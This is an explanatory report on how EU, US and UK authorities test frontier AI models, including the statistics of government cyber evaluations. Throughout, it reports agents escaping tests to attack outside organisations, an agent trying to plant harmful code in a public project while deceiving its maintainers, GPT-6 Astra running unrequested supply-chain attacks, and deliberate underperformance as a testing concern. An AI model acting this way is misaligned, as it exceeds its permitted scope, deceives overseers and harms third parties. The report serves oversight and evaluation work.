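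The rules on experts are weaker than those of other EU agencies. According to Uuk, the European Medicines Agency checks for jobs in the pharmaceutical industry over the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare interests from the past five. He accepts that AI has fewer qualified people, and would let experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028. That shortage is a weaker justification for having no rule on later employment. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient, and requiring a 12-month wait before taking one would reduce that incentive without shrinking today's pool of experts very much.

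Because there are no periodic penalties, a developer can keep refusing to hand over a model without its fine necessarily growing in proportion to the delay. The Commission can take the duration of a breach into account when it sets the fine, but only up to the 3% maximum.

The Commission also doesn't have to publish anything about an evaluation. It has good reason to withhold trade secrets and details that could help criminals. But if it doesn't publish even a summary, outsiders can't tell whether it tested a model or how thoroughly.

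### The first requests

Mondaq dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 29 August 2026, five days later than Mätzler's account. It reports that some developers of very advanced models had to answer questions about security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 other requests went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright law. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, but links the figure of more than 30 companies to safety and security instead.

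Most of the requests concerned copyright and missing paperwork. The smaller group is more relevant to dangerous abilities, but even in those requests the AI Office asked how others had tested the models.

On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen described the safety requests at the Dublin summit. The press linked them to the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office put further questions to both companies on 6 November. Virkkunen told ECO that the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

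The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, which reports that it sent each company two requests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the questions about the incidents dated from October. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

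No Article 92 evaluation is publicly known as of early December 2026. The spokesperson's statement makes it very unlikely that the Commission has begun one of an OpenAI or Anthropic model, but it could have begun testing another company's model without announcing it. The formal proceedings that Bloomberg describes would not show that an evaluation had begun, because they prepare a possible fine and the Commission can do either without the other.

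### Unreleased models and foreign developers

The Act may not cover a model that its developer is still testing, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts consider the Act inapplicable to the incidents for this reason.

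A Commission official takes a different view, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the official thinks they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This makes sense as policy, since people outside the company need protection from an escaped agent whether or not the model is on sale. But it is hard to read the definition this way, because a break-in doesn't place a model on the market.

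The Commission has two better arguments. First, the exemption covers only models that are not yet on the market, so a developer can hardly rely on it if the model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped from a test. The AI Office has asked which models were involved. Second, Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Recital 97 supports this argument. As gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) notes, the recital preserves the developer's obligations once the model reaches the market, so a developer might have to answer for how it handled those risks, but only after releasing the model.

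The Commission can demand access to a "general-purpose AI model", but before release the developer can argue that its model does not yet meet that definition. Compulsory tests will therefore usually happen after customers have started using the model. American and British officials can test models earlier, by agreement with developers.

The Commission has even less power to evaluate a model that the developer never releases. Recital 97 excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as these processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could keep its most capable model for its own research and sell only a weaker one. Officials could then test only the weaker model, even though the stronger one might do more damage if it escaped.

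The European Commission says the rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, which makes foreign developers easier to reach. The Commission can fine a California company that sells to European customers, basing the fine on its worldwide sales, and can restrict its access to the market. These penalties would have little effect on a developer with no business in Europe, even if criminals used its model against European hospitals. Political pressure may protect some companies that do sell there. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to increase tensions.

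### Asking first and testing later

Documents answer some questions better than a test does, which is the best argument for beginning with them. After the escape of OpenAI's agents, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had broken into other organisations, Hardwareluxx reports. The Commission could not learn how many times the same models had escaped before by running them itself. It would need the company's records, and sometimes a contractor's. According to KultureGeek, the misconfiguration behind those three cases was at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner. Article 91 lets the Commission question the developer but doesn't mention its contractors.

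Requesting documents first also improves the later test, because officials can see what the developer has already tried and focus on what it left out. A developer is also less likely to win in court if the Commission first asked for the information and can explain why the answers weren't enough. Losing a case about access to model weights could deter officials from requesting access again.

Starting with documents also makes the AI Office depend on the developer's account when it decides whether to check that account. An incomplete file gives officials a reason to test the model, but they may not test it if the developer has made an honest mistake in a file that is complete and convincing. For models with systemic risk, the second ground in Article 92 can prevent this, but only if the AI Office is willing to test models whose paperwork looks fine.

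The process is also slow. More than three months after the first requests, the Commission was still assessing replies. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. If a test begins only after several rounds of letters, the model may be near the end of its commercial life by the time officials have a result. They could still learn something about the developer's methods, but the result would come too late for most of the people who used the model.

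The EU has been slow to fine technology companies before. The Commission opened investigations under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph. He thinks the investigations were still useful because platforms began to take the law more seriously. That could happen with AI too, although a platform under investigation must expect officials to examine its conduct, while AI developers have so far only had to answer letters.

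The law allows the AI Office to move faster than this. It could test a few of the most capable models for systemic risk each year, soon after their release, and request documents from the developers of the others. It would have to consult the Board and give reasons for each test, and it would need enough skilled people to run the tests. Developers would then have to prepare for a test before they knew whether the Commission doubted their paperwork.

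## Government testing by agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom

American and British officials have no power like the one in Article 92, so they need a developer's consent to test its models. The largest American developers have mostly consented, so both governments have often had access to a model before the European Commission could have demanded it.

### What an agreement contains

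On 5 May 2026, CAISI, the US testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit new instructions from the Commerce Secretary. Both companies had earlier agreed to provide their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

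Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in June and believes the model can't break into a well-defended company network. In May, the developer gives CAISI access, often to a version with reduced safeguards or none, and CAISI runs its own tests. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government, regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where a weapons expert can ask the model questions that most of the developer's staff aren't cleared to read.

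If the model breaks into the network, CAISI can tell the developer, which may add safeguards, postpone the launch or release the model unchanged. CAISI describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". Officials are not blocking releases under these agreements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

A developer has good reasons to agree to government testing. It gets a second opinion from people with classified knowledge, and the tests can overlap with its own final checks, so they may not delay the launch. It also gains some goodwill from a government that can hurt it in other ways.

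CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, a lot for a small office, and some were of unreleased models. The announcement doesn't say which models it tested or how often a developer changed one as a result. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

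### Executive Order 14409

The day before CAISI's announcement, news reports claimed that the Trump administration was considering a much stricter policy of mandatory review of AI models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says the reports named Anthropic's Mythos model as the catalyst.

The administration seems to have dropped the idea of mandatory review within weeks. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed the signing of an order on AI security in late May, and that Trump signed a nearly identical one on 2 June. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences between the versions. The signed order cuts the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30 (some in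 the industry had wanted 14) and adds the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. Neither change affects whether review is mandatory, so the administration had probably dropped that requirement before it wrote the May draft.

The text of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and the defence of secret networks, decides which models are above it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers do the following:

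- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it;
- help choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners. Officials would therefore see the model earlier than they would under the common press description, which places the 30 days before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered two days would still comply. The order also rules out mandatory licensing. It creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that fears leaks has to look for protection in a separate agreement or in other laws.

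CAISI has a small role under the order. In May it had described itself as the industry's primary point of contact for testing, but the order only requires the agencies in charge to consult the Commerce Secretary, through CAISI's parent institute. The order's threshold doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, two of CAISI's main concerns. A model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at virology would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

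The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because no one outside the agency can catch its errors. The article proposes that research centres with long-standing defence contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, which makes them more independent than most private evaluators. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

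### Export controls on two Claude models

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, his administration in effect took two models off the market.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States, among them Anthropic employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

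Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. The company called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way.

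The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after the ban, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5, but Bove calls the result a "fragile truce" (2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

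The American government can therefore stop a model, even though its testing agreements give it no such power. Export controls are a crude way to do this because they only restrict what foreigners receive. A developer that could verify citizenship might have kept selling the same model to Americans, including criminals. Anthropic also had to act immediately, on evidence that it says it never saw in detail, whereas a developer facing an EU fine can see the case against it and reply before the Commission decides. Anthropic didn't dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

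The episode makes it harder to say how voluntary the agreements are. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its rules on autonomous weapons. A developer in conflict with the government may cooperate with testers mainly to avoid something worse, but it may also worry that their findings will be used to justify the next ban. It isn't obvious which fear is stronger. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

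### The August framework

The administration completed the voluntary framework in early August and went through it with companies at the White House on the 4th. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

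Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, few employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release.

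Testing a near-final version lets officials examine roughly what customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix what they find.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Officials can download a released open model and test it without anyone's consent. But nobody can recall an open model, so testing before release matters more for it than for an equally capable closed model. This makes the exclusion hard to justify on security grounds.

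The White House had a better case for keeping the test questions secret than for withholding the procedure. Companies could know how long a review lasts, who may see their model and how the government picks trusted partners without learning any of the test questions. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear even whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

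Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy is a particular problem for a voluntary scheme because companies have to know about it to join. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), some in the industry feared this would keep out firms the White House hadn't briefed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who say Washington may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

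### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to give the government explicit power to hold back a model. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026 (MeriTalk). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

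| Proposal | Who could hold a model back | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, whose recommendations the developer would generally have to carry out before release | The model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |

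Gottheimer and Lawler's bill is the closest to the mandatory review that the White House considered in May. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model, along with information about its training and safety tests, before releasing it or a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to test the model, with a possible 30-day extension. If it didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but if the NSA had too few testers, dangerous models could be released untested.

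Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The department probably could not have stopped Fable 5 with a letter under such a law, and a narrow jailbreak probably would not have met the billion-dollar standard. Anthropic's preference for a judge is understandable because it received that letter, but a developer can release a model in a day, and a court case takes longer.

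None of these proposals had become law by early December. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

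*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes there and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, in which case the bill could lose some of the Republican votes it would need. The administration still prefers voluntary arrangements. In early December it was setting dates with the companies that had signed its White House Accord, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

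### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament gives it powers over developers, so it can't demand a model, fine a company that refuses or delay a release. Its access goes back to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their new models before release. The British government has since signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, that describe cooperation in broad terms and aren't legally binding.

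UK AISI publishes more than CAISI now does. It announced in early 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods confidential and publish only selected results, excluding commercial secrets and national security information. It can be candid, as it was about its unfinished tests of GPT-6 Astra, even though it depends on the company's goodwill and could easily have omitted them. But it doesn't have to publish anything about a given model, and outsiders can't tell how many of its findings remain private.

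The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said later that year that a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. No such bill had appeared by September 2026.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, British and EU officials both wanted to examine Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. UK AISI was able to test the model directly. By mid-May, the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic but still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber.

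The Commission couldn't enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models until August, so this is not clear evidence that agreements work better than legislation. In May it was asking for voluntary access, as the British were, and it was less well prepared. UK AISI had been testing frontier models for more than two years. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, could not yet say whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, the AI Office or another department would receive OpenAI's model, or how they would protect it. A developer will want to know both before handing over a powerful hacking tool. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had formally requested Mythos, Regnier avoided the question.

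The Commission might not do better today. It can demand access to a model on the EU market, but Anthropic could have argued that a preview for a few chosen partners was not yet on the market. The Commission could have replied that supplying a product to even one business customer can count as placing it on the market, but settling the dispute could have taken longer than the preview lasted.

The British advantage didn't last either. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access before the release, and the institute had no way to require early access.

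### What each route can deliver

As of early December 2026, agreements have led to far more testing than the law has. CAISI alone had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, while no evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act is publicly known. This is partly because the Americans had a head start of about two years, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. But the British and American bodies have also repeatedly tested models before release, which the EU's powers will rarely allow.

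Cooperation also improves the tests. A developer's engineers know which tools bring out a model's abilities and can explain why a test keeps failing. The Commission can demand access to the model, but ordering the engineers to be helpful would be much harder. A company that resents an evaluation can obey every instruction and still leave the testers to find the right prompts themselves.

Agreements are weakest with the developers that most need checking, because a careless company has more to fear from a test and is more likely to decline. Meta was not among CAISI's announced partners in May. In August it became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, according to Nolan. Taking part in a testing scheme does not rule out such breaches, since OpenAI and Anthropic had them too, but officials know less about the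 models of a company that does not take part.

Incident reporting also depends on willing participation. After the escapes of 2026, American agencies issued ten practices for handling AI agents that get around their operators' controls, including notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary. The EU requires reports, but the Commission's complaints about those it received suggest that a legal requirement alone doesn't ensure they are complete.

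If a public body that tests by agreement publishes a damning report, the developer may be slower to hand over its next model or may leave less time to test it. This gives the body an incentive to soften its findings, much like an auditor who hopes to be hired again, though there is no evidence that UK AISI or CAISI has done so for this reason. The European Commission depends less on developers' goodwill because it can compel access to a model once it is on sale.

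A government can use both voluntary agreements and legal compulsion. The Commission can accept early access from a willing developer, as it was offered with GPT-5.5 Cyber, and reserve Article 92 for companies that refuse. Kyle's plan would have given Britain a similar arrangement by backing the existing cooperation with a legal duty. The threat of compulsion might slightly reduce the companies' goodwill, but Anthropic and OpenAI already sell their models in the EU under that threat.

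## How a government test is run and what its results can show

Once a public body has access to a model, by agreement or by law, it has to turn a general concern into something it can count. In April 2026, UK AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could take over a company's computer network without human help, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the test, which followed the same steps as most other tests.

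### One test from start to finish

Testers first define who the attacker is, what the attacker already has, and what would count as success. UK AISI assumed an attacker who already had access to a small, poorly defended network and left everything else to the model. This assumption limits every later conclusion. A successful run can't show whether the model could have got into the network itself, because the testers gave it that access.

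Next they choose the tasks. UK AISI has short hacking problems, 95 of them according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, at four levels of difficulty. Each problem tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack takes many steps in a row. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and a single failure ends the attack, it completes all 32 only 19% of the time. UK AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several computers. The range in this test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network.

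The testers also need the right version of the model. Developers save many versions during training, called checkpoints, and a result for one may not hold for the next. UK AISI often tests a model's abilities with the developer's classifiers switched off.

To elicit Mythos Preview's capabilities, UK AISI let it use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, and UK AISI expects it would have done better with more. The result therefore depends partly on the token limit.

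Testers repeat the run because a model may take a different route each time. They then have to choose how to score the results. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average includes progress made in the seven failed runs, which the count of complete takeovers leaves out. But the steps aren't equally difficult, and an attacker who completes 22 of them may gain nothing.

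UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the range. Such human comparisons are often weaker than they look. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its short problems and used experts' guesses for the others. Only six of the problems take a human eight hours or more, and UK AISI has few measured times for those six.

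Finally, the testers report what they found. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. UK AISI also reported that the model failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. The model got stuck among the ordinary office computers and never reached that equipment, so the failure is not evidence that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

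### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much testers can conclude also depends on how much of the model they can see and change. People usually distinguish three levels of access, though they don't all define them the same way.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, as a customer does | Whether the safeguards withstand a particular attack; what the model can do at a minimum |
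| Grey-box | Also switch off some safeguards, read the model's written reasoning, or train it further through the developer's systems | Whether a failure came from the safeguards or from a lack of ability |
| White-box | Also change the model's weights and examine its internal computations | How much ability further training brings out; whether there are signs that the model is holding back |

If a model with all its safeguards refuses to attack a network, testers with black-box access learn that this request didn't work. With grey-box access, they can switch off the classifiers and try again, as UK AISI does under its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If the model still fails, it may lack the ability, or it may be underperforming on purpose. With white-box access, testers can investigate further by training the model on similar tasks. If the model succeeds after a little training, it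 probably had most of the ability already. If it still fails, the testers have better evidence that it lacks the ability, but not proof, since they may have chosen the wrong training.

How much access testers need depends on the purpose of the test. A test of a commercial chatbot's safeguards should still use the public version. For an open-weight model, white-box testing is the realistic test because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. This safeguard worked well, but its protection didn't necessarily last after further training. Testers with only black-box access would have seen that the safeguard worked without learning that retraining could undo it.

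### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are few, and chance alone could have produced three successes from quite different underlying success rates. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If X is the number of successes in ten attempts and p is the true rate:

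P(X ≥ 3) = 0.025 when p ≈ 6.7%

P(X ≤ 3) = 0.025 when p ≈ 65.2%

The test therefore leaves open whether Mythos Preview succeeds in one attempt out of fifteen or in nearly two out of three.

In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result is about 26% to 88%. The two checkpoints' intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, so a model with a 45% success rate, for example, could easily have produced both results. If the checkpoints were equally good, nine successes in their twenty attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time by chance.

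The newer checkpoint may still be better even though the intervals overlap. Intervals can overlap even when there is clear evidence of a difference. For example, the intervals for 2 of 10 and 8 of 10 overlap, but chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about 2% of the time. UK AISI also had other evidence of an improvement, because the newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one never had. UK AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint on the first range alone to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

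For some decisions the difference hardly matters. An attacker who can try ten times against separate targets, with a 30% chance each time, has a 97% chance of at least one success. At 6.7%, the bottom of the April interval, that chance is still about half. The first ten runs are probably enough for an official to decide whether the model needs strong safeguards, but they are too few to show how fast models are improving.

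A result of zero successes is the easiest to misread. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n

After ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and after a hundred it could be 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 failed attempts, which is expensive when each attempt is long. On a later and harder range, one model's typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At that rate, 300 runs would cost almost $130,000 and take about 12,800 hours in total, although testers can run many attempts in parallel.

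These calculations account only for chance variation. They assume that the attempts are independent and that the testers set up the range correctly, and UK AISI had trouble with both assumptions in July.

### The July runs

On 25 July 2026, UK AISI began a routine comparison of an existing range with a new one. It tested seven models in 122 runs with the developers' classifiers switched off, and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

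In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the people responsible for the project. A human reviewer rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on people being careful.

UK AISI stresses that no agent escaped from a closed test environment. The institute had opened the internet connection itself, a risk that had seemed acceptable in earlier years, and concedes that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several that they weren't, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted limits. The programmer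 Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing classifiers.

Nobody at UK AISI was monitoring the runs live. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and then contained it within about an hour. OpenAI learned of its model's involvement on 3 August. As in the developers' own incidents that summer, the people running the test had overestimated how well they had contained it. Public ownership and the lack of a commercial motive did not prevent this mistake. A government that tests more models for dangerous abilities will also create more chances for such accidents.

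Counting runs can mislead when they influence one another. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), but most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and other material online for later agents to find and use. These runs weren't independent, so the interval for ten independent attempts doesn't apply to them.

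UK AISI has since tightened its network controls and is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress. It also planned to have METR review the incident. It has published a good deal about its own mistakes, which helps other evaluators avoid them, but the maintainers of the software project never agreed to take part in the experiment.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated world

To find out whether the next model, GPT-6 Astra, would behave in the same way, UK AISI gave it a hacking exercise before OpenAI released it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Other language models simulated everything the agent did and saw, so nothing it did could reach a real computer. Because the cyber classifiers were off, the test measured what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it.

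Astra completed a supply-chain attack, an attack through software other people rely on, in 29.2% of the runs. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of its runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

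Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and this counts partly in its favour. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. OpenAI could object that the reply partly invited Astra to go ahead, except in cases where the instructions had already ruled the targets out.

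OpenAI had given a more favourable account in its system card on 3 September, describing Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. It had rerun a large set of its own staff's programming tasks in a simulation and counted signs of serious misbehaviour. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, OpenAI found 34 cases for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

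OpenAI found about one serious case in 1,600 tasks, while UK AISI found an attack in nearly three runs out of ten. Both results can be right because they concern different situations. OpenAI's figure is an average over ordinary office work, where a model rarely has any reason to attack a stranger. UK AISI used a difficult hacking exercise, the kind of task where models had gone beyond their permitted limits in July. A model can behave better than its predecessor in most situations and much worse in a rare one, and the average will hide this if the sample includes few cases of the rare situation.

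The government test clearly added information here by qualifying OpenAI's general claim and reversing the order of the two models in the situation that had recently caused incidents. The finding was less useful in practice than it could have been because UK AISI published it on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began to release the model. It also doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour, since OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it.

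### What the tests added about ability

Government tests have added less to what is known about models' capabilities, at least when developers had already made strong claims. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, and sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. UK AISI's result supported Anthropic's main claim that the model was a step up from earlier ones, but the test range had hardly any defences, so the result didn't show that the model could defeat well-defended companies.

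UK AISI could also put a rival's model through the same test with some of the model's safeguards off, which Anthropic couldn't easily do alone. On expert-level problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Watch reports. The difference is too small to rank the two models with much confidence, but the results suggest that the ability was no longer limited to one company's models. That matters to a government deciding how urgently hospitals and power companies need better defences.

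UK AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, tests what "The Last Ones" did not. It simulates a fictional research company with separate networks, encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on its computers, and the builders planted no route for an attacker to find. An American security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The work took five months, and UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

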